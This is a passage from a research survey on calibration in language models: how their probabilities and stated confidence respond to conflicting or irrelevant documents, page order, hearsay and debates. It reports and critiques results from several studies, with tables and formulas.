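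| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 | −5.4 points |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 | −4.8 points |
| Both, wrong page first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 | −6.0 points |

The model's confidence in its answer fell when a wrong page was added to the correct one, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. When the wrong page came first, accuracy fell by 20 points and confidence by 6. Average confidence was also almost the same with two conflicting pages as with a single misleading one, so it did not distinguish the two cases.

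The high confidence with only a wrong page is partly a result of the prompt. A model told to answer from the context may confidently repeat the page's claim without treating it as true. The instruction can't explain high confidence when two pages conflict, because it then favours neither answer. The method also ignores any probability the model gave to other replies, such as "It depends".

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the results when a model was shown both pages, with the wrong one first, compared with the correct page alone.

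| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in confidence (points) | ECE with both pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3 | 6.2 | 0.232 |
| Meditron3-8B | 19.1 | 9.7 | 0.022 |
| Phi-4 | 26.7 | 5.7 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0 | 1.7 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 1.8 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.0 | 10.7 | 0.035 |

Qwen3.5-9B came closest to tracking the conflict, since its confidence fell nearly as much as its accuracy. Qwen3-4B's confidence barely fell, even though its logit margin shrank by 7.5 on average, because its logits were so far apart to begin with. A researcher who looked only at margins would conclude that the conflict strongly affected this model.

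Zhang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities clustered near 100% in every condition, whereas those of its medical version, Meditron, spread out when the pages conflicted. One of their examples is the question "Can cell phones cause cancer?", to which the correct answer is "no". Meditron gave "no" a probability of 0.74 without a page, 0.96 with the correct page and 0.59 with the wrong one. Llama gave "no" a probability of 0.72 without a page and 0.57 with the correct page, but with the wrong page it answered "yes" with a probability of 0.87.

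### The same pages in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, two pages should have the same combined effect in either order, unless the order is evidence of their quality. Search engines often put better pages first, but nothing in these prompts suggested that the pages were ranked by quality. Still, Han and colleagues found that swapping the pages changed the answer in 18.6% of cases on average, ranging from 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first, by 2.1 to 19.3 points, though the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was not statistically significant.

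At least one of these flips happened when the model was highly confident, which matters more than a flip when it is close to 50% on each answer. Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol and given two pages, one that recommended exercise for this purpose and one that denied any direct effect. It answered "yes" when the page recommending exercise came first and "no" when the other did, and its confidence rounded to 100% both times. Across all models and cases, putting the wrong page first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and confidence by only 1.1.

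Zhang and colleagues ran the same conditions on eight models, and four of them were more accurate when the correct page came last, by between 0.2 and 5.9 points. One was Meditron3-8B, which scored 79.6% with the correct page first and 79.8% with it last. In the later study by Han and colleagues, the same model scored 78.5% with the correct page first and 71.3% with it last. Both studies worded the prompts the same way, but Han and colleagues presented them as chat messages where a model supported this. That might explain the difference, in which case formatting alone can create an order effect.

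Other work finds that order matters too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) starts models with one document on each side of a question and then adds more. Repeated documents change the answer less often than when the model starts with only its own knowledge, and the paper suggests that early text acts as an anchor. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that new evidence generally moves probability estimates in the right direction, but that its order also affects them. In one test, the correlation between the entropy of the probabilities and the exact Bayesian value rose from about zero to 0.74 after calibration.

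### Why certainty can rise when a conflict appears

Adding a wrong page to a correct one lowered the confidence of all six models, whichever page came first. Adding a correct page to a wrong one had mixed effects, even though it also left the models with two pages that disagreed. When the correct page came first, confidence rose in Phi-4 and the three Qwen models, barely changed in Meditron and fell in Llama. When it came second, confidence rose only in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

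Han and colleagues suggest that uncertainty often reflects whichever page dominates the answer, rather than the contradiction itself. If so, a model that settles on the first page can become more certain even though the second contradicts it. The order effects offer some support for this. Swapping the pages changed accuracy most for Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It also changed their margins most, by 2.2 to 3.2, compared with at most 0.2 for the other three models.

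This explanation fits Llama less well. Putting a correct page before the wrong one raised Llama's accuracy from 34% to 71%, so Llama must have relied on the correct page in many cases, yet its certainty fell. Qwen3.5-9B's margin rose by about 0.2 regardless of where the correct page appeared, so if that page dominated, its position wasn't the reason.

What the models already knew could also explain the asymmetry. They answered 82% of cases correctly with no page at all, so a wrong page usually contradicted something they had learned. The wrong page alone was therefore often a context-memory conflict and not a conflict-free starting point. Suppose that a model's memory and each page are all independent and right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for the correct answer:

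| Evidence besides memory | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Correct page only | 0.94 |
| Both pages | 0.80 |
| Wrong page only | 0.50 |

Adding the wrong page to the correct one should lower confidence from 0.94 to 0.80, while adding the correct page to the wrong one should raise it from 0.50 to 0.80. So a rise in confidence alone doesn't show that a model has overlooked the conflict.

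Bayes' rule does not justify the rest of the pattern, including the effect of order. In this example, confidence should be 30 points higher with both pages than with the wrong page alone, but the models' average confidence differed by less than one point.

Separating the two explanations would require sorting the cases by what each model answered without a page. If memory explains the certainty, a correct page should raise it mainly when the model already knew the answer. Under the dominance explanation, certainty should be high whichever page determines the answer, regardless of what the model knew. The averages Han and colleagues report could reflect a mixture of both.

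### Using confidence to decide when not to answer

Even if a system's confidence is too high overall, it could still be useful for deciding which cases to answer and which to abstain on. Han and colleagues found that answering only about the most confident three quarters, half or quarter of cases raised accuracy by a modest 6 to 10 points when both pages were present with the wrong one first. With only a wrong page, this policy slightly lowered accuracy.

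They therefore combined confidence with a second signal in what they call a conflict-aware abstention score:

score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

Risk is a separate detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is wrong despite a confidence above 70%. The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests, which makes the score half the confidence minus half the risk. If the answer to one question has a confidence of 95% and a risk of 0.60, it scores 0.175. If the answer to a second question has a confidence of 75% and a risk of 0.10, it scores 0.325. The system would therefore answer the second question first, whereas ranking by confidence alone would put the first question ahead.

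| Pages supplied | Target share of cases answered | Accuracy using confidence alone | Accuracy using the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page only | 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% |
| Wrong page only | 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% |
| Wrong page only | 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% |
| Both, wrong page first | 75% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| Both, wrong page first | 50% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Both, wrong page first | 25% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

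The comparison isn't quite fair at the lower targets. When the target was 25% and both pages were present, models answered 25% of cases on average with the combined score but 40% with confidence alone. This was partly because some models gave many answers nearly identical confidence, so there was no way to pick out the top quarter. The combined score still improves accuracy substantially where both methods answer the same share of cases. Meditron answered about 23% of the conflicting cases with either method, and its accuracy was 97.6% with the combined score and 79.1% with confidence alone.

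The score's detector is trained to detect confident errors, so it does not learn to recognise conflict, despite the score's name. Han and colleagues also trained and tested it separately for each condition, and when every case in a condition has two opposing pages, the presence of conflict can't help to rank the cases. To use the score as tested, a developer would need to know which condition applied, including whether the only page available was wrong.

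The detector could also have learned which of the 81 questions a model tends to get wrong, which would not help with new questions. Its inputs include numerical summaries of the question and the pages. Han and colleagues used 80% of the 920 cases for training and 20% for testing, and they do not mention keeping all cases of a question in the same part. With so few questions, a random split would put most of them in both parts.

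Han and colleagues also tried a detector that relied less directly on knowing which answers were wrong. It learned to predict whether the model's confidence had fallen by more than 30 points from its level with the correct page. Its AUROC for identifying errors was 0.46 with only a wrong page and 0.58 with both pages, lower than confidence alone (0.48 and 0.66) and well below the main detector (0.72 and 0.73). This suggests that a large fall in confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Han and colleagues call this detector "cross-condition", but it used inputs from the condition being tested, so the result doesn't show how a detector trained on one condition would perform on another. The 2022 calibrators failed on unfamiliar conflicts, which is more direct evidence that such transfer is difficult.

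### Irrelevant passages are an easier test

A model that handles unhelpful documents well may still handle contradictory ones badly. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models mixtures of passages that contained the answer and passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. They tested Llama models in English and Qwen models in Chinese, mainly at about 7 billion parameters.

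Confidence was measured as the share of 16 sampled answers to each question that matched the most common one. It was then evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always reported 50% would score 0.25.

| Passages supplied | Brier score, Llama in English | Brier score, Qwen in Chinese |
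|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 helpful, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 helpful, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

One helpful passage greatly improved the Brier score, and adding ten irrelevant ones made almost no difference. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a model that is confident and nearly always right will have a low Brier score. Still, the models could evidently find the useful passage among the others. But a model cannot use relevance to choose between contradictory documents, because both address the question.

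When every passage was irrelevant, the models became overconfident in the answers they gave but also refused more often. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it had the knowledge to answer when it was given no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when it was given ten irrelevant ones. The Brier scores exclude refusals, so they don't reflect this increase. The increase also violates Soudani and colleagues' fifth axiom, under which an irrelevant document should leave uncertainty about the same.

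Zhou and colleagues found that the change in a model's uncertainty could be useful even though its level was unreliable. Their method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the added passages to judge whether it already knows the answer, and considers refusing only if the model doesn't seem to know. When an unmodified model was given ten irrelevant passages, refusing whenever uncertainty passed a fixed threshold led to a correct answer or proper refusal in 43.7% of cases. The new method raised this to 52.3% and reduced unnecessary refusals from 77% to 28%. They tested it in an idealised setting where every passage was unhelpful, so the results may not hold where some passages are right and others wrong.

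Entropy can also be a weak signal of whether the supplied documents support an answer. *INTRYGUE* (2026) measures the highest entropy at any point in each answer and compares supported answers with hallucinated ones. The two groups overlap heavily on both datasets it examines.

### Evidence from larger models

These experiments measured probabilities only in small models. Zhang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, but recorded only their accuracy. GPT-4o was right in 94.5% of cases when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 83.3% and 78.8%. Page order therefore affected these models' answers too, but the results don't show whether their confidence fell.

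In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small for separate signs of four kinds of uncertainty that entropy cannot distinguish: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt.

As a first check, the researchers compared the models' activations on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair created a given kind of uncertainty without naming it, and the other did not create it. The researchers then identified the words that each difference in activations made more likely. These included "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, and "cannot" and "unable" for missing information. This suggests that the models represent the two situations differently internally, regardless of what they write.

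For their main method, Braun and colleagues built a direction for each kind of uncertainty by contrasting words that express doubt with words that express certainty. They scored how closely a model's activations align with these directions, then multiplied that score by the average entropy of the model's reasoning. They tested how well the result separated right from wrong answers on four sets of questions, comparing only responses of similar length because wrong answers tend to be longer. The AUROC was 0.68 for Gemma, 0.71 for Qwen and 0.68 for Magistral, while entropy alone scored 0.66, 0.69 and 0.63.

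Braun and colleagues also found that adding the directions to the models' activations could make a model hesitate even on simple questions, which indicates that the directions affect behaviour. But their questions came from ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge and did not include sets of opposing documents, so the tests do not show whether the "conflicting evidence" signal rises when a model reads two pages that disagree and stays low when the pages agree.

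## Do the confidence levels that models state respond to contrary evidence?

Most users see only the confidence a model states, not its probabilities. In the most direct test, which put true and false sentences into the same passage, stated confidence barely fell. Models do change their stated confidence when given a single new fact that counts against their answer. In debates, however, they grew more confident as opposing arguments accumulated. Other studies suggest that stated confidence is a better indicator of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

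### True sentences, false sentences and both together

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on questions from SciQ (science), TriviaQA and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Each question had a supporting text, and the researchers used language models to write altered versions of it. The table shows the versions for a question about which organelles animal cells use to convert food into energy (mitochondria).

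| Name in the study | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | The original supporting sentences | Animals use mitochondria |
| Incomplete | About half of the original sentences | An animal that needs energy eats food |
| Conflicting | A false counterpart of every sentence | Animals use chloroplasts |
| Contradictory | The original sentences plus false counterparts of half of them | Animals use mitochondria, and animals use chloroplasts |
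| Irrelevant | The text for a different question | A flat tyre changes shape |
| Coincidental | The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | A discussion brings mitochondria to mind |

The "conflicting" text contains only false sentences, so it can conflict only with what the model learned in training (a context-memory conflict). The "contradictory" text mixes true and false sentences, so it is the one that tests how the model handles disagreement within the evidence. "False only" and "mixed" are clearer names for the two.

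Kim and colleagues measured stated confidence by asking the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also measured confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer and from repeated answers to the same question. The table gives average stated confidence in per cent, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model and questions | No evidence | True only | False only | Mixed |
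|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 85.1 (67.0) | 94.3 (84.1) | 82.7 (57.2) | 94.5 (84.7) |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 82.7 (84.6) | 92.2 (87.9) | 79.7 (70.2) | 92.5 (86.9) |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 74.0 (7.8) | 99.8 (95.1) | 93.1 (2.3) | 94.9 (77.7) |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 92.5 (73.0) | 98.6 (91.5) | 87.5 (67.5) | 97.7 (90.5) |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 91.5 (94.0) | 93.3 (96.0) | 86.6 (86.0) | 92.6 (95.5) |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 92.4 (24.0) | 99.1 (97.0) | 88.3 (16.5) | 95.7 (96.0) |

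Compared with no evidence, the false-only text had no significant effect on stated confidence (p = 0.99), but confidence did change in every row. It fell by 2 to 5 points in five of the six rows and rose by 19 points in the other, so the average change was almost exactly zero. The test appears to treat each row as a single observation, since running it on the six row averages reproduces the reported p-value. GPT-4o's confidence fell in all three of its rows, and for that model alone Kim and colleagues found a significant fall (p = 0.003).

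The exception is GPT-3.5 on mathematics. Without help it solved only 8% of the problems, so it usually had no correct answer for the false text to contradict. Given false explanations, it was right 2% of the time and stated 93% confidence. This resembles the health experiment, where models given only a misleading page were also highly confident. On tasks where GPT-3.5 could answer many of the questions without help, its confidence fell by much less than its accuracy. On TriviaQA, for instance, its confidence fell by 3 points and its accuracy by 14. The two drops were closer for GPT-4o, at 5 points for confidence and 8 for accuracy.

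Models stated significantly higher confidence with the mixed text than with no evidence (p = 0.035). Kim and colleagues conclude that models treat contradictory evidence like golden evidence. But this increase is not in itself an error, because the mixed text has two true sentences for every false one, and a reader who knew nothing about cells could reasonably gain some confidence from it.

A better control is the text with only true sentences. Adding the false sentences lowered stated confidence by 1.6 points on average, and never by as much as one point on SciQ and TriviaQA. The same statistical test applied to these averages gives a p-value of about 0.13. The models expressed more doubt after reading irrelevant text, such as a passage about flat tyres, than after reading text with false claims, such as that animals use both mitochondria and chloroplasts. Irrelevant text lowered confidence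 by 6.4 points compared with no evidence, a change just short of significance (p = 0.059).

The models' accuracy mostly justified their high confidence. In five of the six rows, adding false sentences changed accuracy by no more than one point, so a model that sharply lowered its confidence would have become less well calibrated. If the models could identify the false sentences, high confidence was reasonable. Knowledge from training may have helped them do this. They may also have followed the majority, or whichever sentences came first, as the true ones do in the published example. When Kim and colleagues added false sentences on SciQ until there were as many as true ones, neither confidence nor accuracy changed much. That makes a simple majority rule unlikely on SciQ, but knowledge from training or sentence order could still explain the result.

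The mixed text is also an unusual kind of conflict because it contradicts itself within one passage, as if a single writer had been careless. A model might discount that kind of contradiction and still take it seriously when two web pages by separate authors disagree.

### Confidence and the quality of the source

In a second task, Kim and colleagues kept the correct answer in the evidence and varied how reliable the evidence looked. Using SciQ, they compared authoritative sources with anonymous ones, detailed text with general text, recent findings with older ones, and controlled experiments with casual observation.

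The stronger versions of the text significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015), as they should. They had no significant effect on the probabilities of the words in the answer (p = 0.758) or on accuracy (p = 0.486). In some comparisons, accuracy was higher with the weaker version. A model given authoritative or detailed text could therefore state higher confidence while being right less often.

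This response is in the right direction, because better sources deserve more trust. But a model can respond this way just by reacting to impressive wording, which would also explain why impossible statistics were so persuasive in the workplace experiment. The task never included a strong source that conflicted with a weak one, so it can't show whether stated confidence reflects the balance between them.

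### One new fact at a time

Newer models clearly adjust their stated confidence when given a single new fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, ranging from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Jhang illustrates the task with wet ground and passers-by holding umbrellas, which suggest rain. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. The real items come from δ-SNLI, a dataset in which people wrote one sentence that strengthens a conclusion about a photograph and another that weakens it. In separate conversations, a model estimated the probability of the conclusion without a new sentence, with the strengthening one and with the weakening one. The main measure is directional movement, the average change in the direction that the dataset's label calls for:

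movement = [(probability after strengthening − starting probability) + (starting probability − probability after weakening)] ÷ 2

If a model starts at 60%, rises to 85% with a strengthening sentence and falls to 35% with a weakening one, its movement is 25 points. The starting probability cancels out, so the measure is half the difference between the two final probabilities. A model that starts at 40%, rises to 90% with the strengthening sentence and stays at 40% with the weakening one would also score 25. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model gives enough weight to contrary evidence.

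Stated confidence moved in the right direction in all 15 configurations, by between 16.1 and 28.9 points on average. The dataset records only directions, so it can't show whether these movements were the right size, and Jhang makes no claim about this.

Jhang then varied how the sentence was introduced, beginning one version with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that". Hearsay reduced the change in stated confidence by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations, and had no established effect in gpt-oss-120b and one small Qwen model. Some reduction makes sense, since an unnamed speaker may be wrong. But in the configurations run on local machines or through command-line tools, hearsay also made models move in the opposite direction more often. Under Bayes' rule, a report from anyone who is right more often than not should have a weaker effect in the same direction.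 A reversal might be justified if the model took "someone said" as a hint that the claim was false.

The models' stated confidence also depended on how the question was asked. When asked for one probability, models often gave figures of at most 5% or at least 95%. Such figures limit how much change a researcher can measure, because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. This made extreme figures less common in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, stated confidence also moved less in response to evidence, by as much as 13.7 points, although in one it moved 0.5 points more. Two studies that ask for confidence in different ways could therefore reach different conclusions about how strongly the same model responds to the same evidence.

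Each conversation contained at most one new sentence, so no model had to weigh a strengthening sentence against a weakening one. The experiment shows that models can revise a stated probability in the right direction, but it does not test whether they express more doubt when the evidence conflicts.

### Counter-claims about health

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) presented models with evidence against a position they had already taken. The experiment used 12 health claims. Some were clearly false, such as that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Others were overstated, such as that a ketogenic diet makes counting calories largely obsolete. The rest were broadly defensible but worded in absolute terms, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has "zero" benefit beyond 7,500.

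A model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and gave its reasons and confidence. It then wrote a counter-claim. In a second prompt, the researchers showed the model its earlier assessment and the counter-claim, which they attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also cited one of four levels of evidence for the counter-claim, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. They invented the attributions and the studies. The model then rated the original claim again.

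Qi and Lerman summarise the response as Trust Elasticity (TE):

TE = movement towards the counter-claim ÷ (source level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4. A positive score means that the model was persuaded, and a negative score means that it moved further from the counter-claim. The table gives the average scores. Those for the last two kinds of claim were derived from the reported differences.

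| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that models are nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims and open to it on others. But their scores are hard to interpret because the formula divides the shift in a model's position by a larger number when the source and evidence are stronger. A two-point shift scores 2 when the source is a Reddit user with a pilot study, but only 0.125 when it is the WHO with a large trial. A model can therefore change its position substantially and still get a low score. When the source was the WHO, all four models moved by between one and two points on the clearly false claims.

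The formula also makes a model that ignores source quality seem most persuadable by weak evidence. If the model shifted by two points whatever the source, its score would be highest for the Reddit user and lowest for the WHO. The shift itself is a better guide to whether a model weighs its sources sensibly. On the absolute claims, average agreement with the original claim fell further as the source became more authoritative, with a drop of about three points for Llama when the source was the WHO. This is probably persuasion, although an appendix describes it as backfire, because a model that had agreed with such a claim would move towards the counter-claim by agreeing less, and most of the scores for these claims are positive.

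Comparisons between models also need some caution because each model wrote its own counter-claims. If a model's stated confidence barely changed, its counter-claims may have been weak.

### Does the stated figure match the model's uncertainty?

For Qwen and Llama, Qi and Lerman could also compare stated confidence with internal uncertainty. They computed the entropy of the model's probabilities over the seven possible ratings and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. Their calibration gap is:

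gap = stated confidence − (1 − scaled entropy)

If a model states 90% confidence but assigns 50% probability to each of two ratings, its scaled entropy is 0.36 and its internal certainty is 0.64. The 0.26 gap between stated confidence and internal certainty counts as overconfidence. The gap is the same whether the two ratings are "agree" and "strongly agree" or "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". In the first case, the split may reflect uncertainty only about how strongly to agree, not about whether the claim is true.

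In Qwen, the gap correlated weakly with the size of the TE score (r = 0.18). In Llama, that correlation was close to zero (0.04), and the score instead rose slightly with the change in entropy (0.19). A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. These results don't help much in predicting when a model will yield, and they don't establish that its stated confidence falls when it is given a counter-claim.

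### Debates in which both sides expect to win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If their estimates add up to more, researchers can detect overconfidence without deciding who was right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten models this way, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models debated six policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, the model that wrote it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

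The researchers ran 60 debates between different models and three further sets of 60 in which a model faced a copy of itself. In one of those three sets, they told the models their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they made the confidence figures public.

| Debate | Average opening figure | Average closing figure | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
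| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies with public figures | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

In the debates between different models, the two sides' stated confidence added up to an average of about 146% at the opening and 167% at the close. Across all 240 debates, both sides ended above 50% in 61.7% of cases, which happens to equal the share above 75% in the first row.

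The debates between copies of the same model are the strongest evidence, because a model may have reason to believe it debates better than a different model, but it can't expect to beat a copy of itself 75% of the time. The assigned side doesn't justify these figures either. Panels of AI judges, who often disagreed with one another, gave the opposition about 70% of the wins in debates between different models. That could justify an opposition speaker's confidence, but its opponent should then have been correspondingly pessimistic.

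Prasad and Nguyen describe the rise in stated confidence as a failure to respond to opposing arguments. Part of the rise may have occurred because each model stated its confidence after writing its own speech for the round but before seeing its opponent's, so it always had one more argument from its own side than from the other. A careful debater would allow for the unseen reply, but the imbalance could still raise stated confidence. The experiment also included no debates with little or no opposition, so it can't separate the effect of contrary arguments from that of defending a position for three rounds.

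The wording might also have raised the figures, because the researchers told models to think of them as dollar amounts in a bet, and someone who is 60% sure of winning at even odds might sensibly bet everything. Still, o3-mini's opening figure was exactly 50 in every debate where it was told that its chance was 50%, which suggests that it treated the figure as a probability. When the researchers used a different prompt, asking models to consider why the opponent might win, the average rise over the debate shrank to 3 points.

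These figures are about the chance of winning, not whether the policy claims are true. A model could expect to win with a position it thinks is probably wrong. The study is evidence about how models judge their own standing under opposition, which is related to, but different from, confidence in a factual answer.

### What a stated figure predicts

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence often predicts errors worse than the probability behind its answer does, but is a good guide to whether the model will stand by that answer. If stated confidence were a report of that probability, the two should predict errors about equally well.

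The experiment had two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten verbal levels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a verbal scale that runs from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with each level covering ten percentage points. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice during the first stage.

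Kumaran compared the stated figure with the probability that the model had given its chosen option, after rescaling that probability to fit accuracy on separate questions. The main measure is a difference between two AUROCs:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

If a confidence score predicts the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.75 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is 0.15. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all without extended reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

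| Measure | Stated confidence, ten levels | Probability of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Decision–truth gap | 0.05 to 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| AUROC for correctness without the shared part (median) | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AUROC for abstention without the shared part (median) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

A positive gap proves little by itself, because stated confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even when it is an honest but imprecise estimate of correctness. For example, if a model always abstains when its stated confidence is below 60%, that confidence will predict abstention perfectly. Kumaran therefore also removed the part of stated confidence that the option's probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. When the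 part of the option's probability that stated confidence could explain was removed instead, the remainder still carried a good deal of information about both abstention and correctness.

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of a model's readiness to commit to an answer. Much the same pattern could arise if the model re-evaluates its answer, forms a new and often wrong estimate of whether it is right, and bases both its stated confidence and its later choice on that estimate. In either case, a user who takes 90% as the chance that the answer is right will often be misled.

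On one of the two question sets, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its stated confidence there carried almost no information.

The pattern also appeared in four models that reason at length before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But the option's probability was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness, as stated confidence was better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make. After a long chain of reasoning, a model may be almost certain which option to write even if it expressed a lot of doubt while reasoning, so the option's final probability captures only a small part of the model's uncertainty. For such models, stated confidence may be the best signal available to a user.

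### Where the figure comes from

Gemma 4's activations give some idea of how the figure arises. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the activations just after the model had written its answer, before it was told that it could abstain. One predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.66. Another predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94.

Kumaran tested whether such a signal has any influence by adding a direction specific to stated confidence to Gemma 4's activations. This changed how the model later chose between answering and abstaining. It is more likely that one internal state influences both the stated confidence and the choice than that writing "90%" causes the model to answer.

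Two other studies changed the stated confidence itself. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering at the position just after the answer raised or lowered the model's reported confidence, while steering at the next position had no effect. The same study finds that the probabilities of the answer's words do not explain the reported figure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger steering shifts stated confidence further, roughly linearly over a wide range. Stated confidence therefore depends on something inside the model, but it is not a copy of the probability the model gave its answer.

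None of these steering and abstention experiments varied conflict between documents, so they concern only the step from internal state to stated confidence.

### Both steps in one experiment

Kim and colleagues did vary the evidence and measure confidence in more than one way, so their results allow a rough check of both steps. The next table shows what happened when they added false sentences to the true ones. It uses confidence from repeated answers as the measure of internal uncertainty.

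| Model and questions | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence from repeated answers | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | −17.4 | −13.8 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | −1.0 | −0.1 | −3.4 |

All changes are in percentage points, and the accuracy figures come from the runs in which models stated their confidence. In most rows the contradiction hardly affected the repeated answers, so there was little new uncertainty for the stated confidence to reflect. Either the models failed to take the contradiction into account, or they correctly dismissed the false sentences.

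The false sentences clearly did harm in only one case, GPT-3.5 on mathematics, where the share of correct answers fell from 95% to 78%. The certainty implied by the model's repeated answers fell almost in proportion, but its stated confidence fell only about a third as much, from 99.8% to 94.9%. On the same problems, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by more than its repeated answers would suggest.

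The probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer would measure its internal uncertainty more directly, but the published figures for mathematics contain errors. For GPT-3.5 without evidence, the reported average confidence is 0.218, the accuracy is 0.098, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.777. That is impossible, because the ECE can't exceed the sum of the average confidence and the accuracy, which is 0.316.

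The gap between the confidence that models stated and the confidence implied by their repeated answers was widest when they had no evidence. Without an explanation, GPT-4o solved between a quarter and a third of the mathematics problems. Its repeated answers implied a confidence of 51%, but it stated 92% on average.

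## Do written answers hedge or report the disagreement?

Few users ask a chatbot for a percentage, so most see its doubt only if the wording of the answer conveys it, and usually it doesn't. Models given both sides of a question mostly state one answer, and in one test without documents they hedged in only a quarter of their wrong answers. It is less clear how much instructions to be balanced help, because ConflictScore, a measure designed to assess this, can give an answer a worse score for reporting the conflict.

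### Few models choose "uncertain"

In an early experiment, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave models the option to express doubt when passages conflicted. The researchers first asked a model a question without documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write an equally fluent passage for a different answer, such as one claiming that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma. They kept only questions on which the model repeated its answer after reading its own passage. Finally, they gave the model both passages and let it choose between its original answer, the rival answer and "Uncertain".

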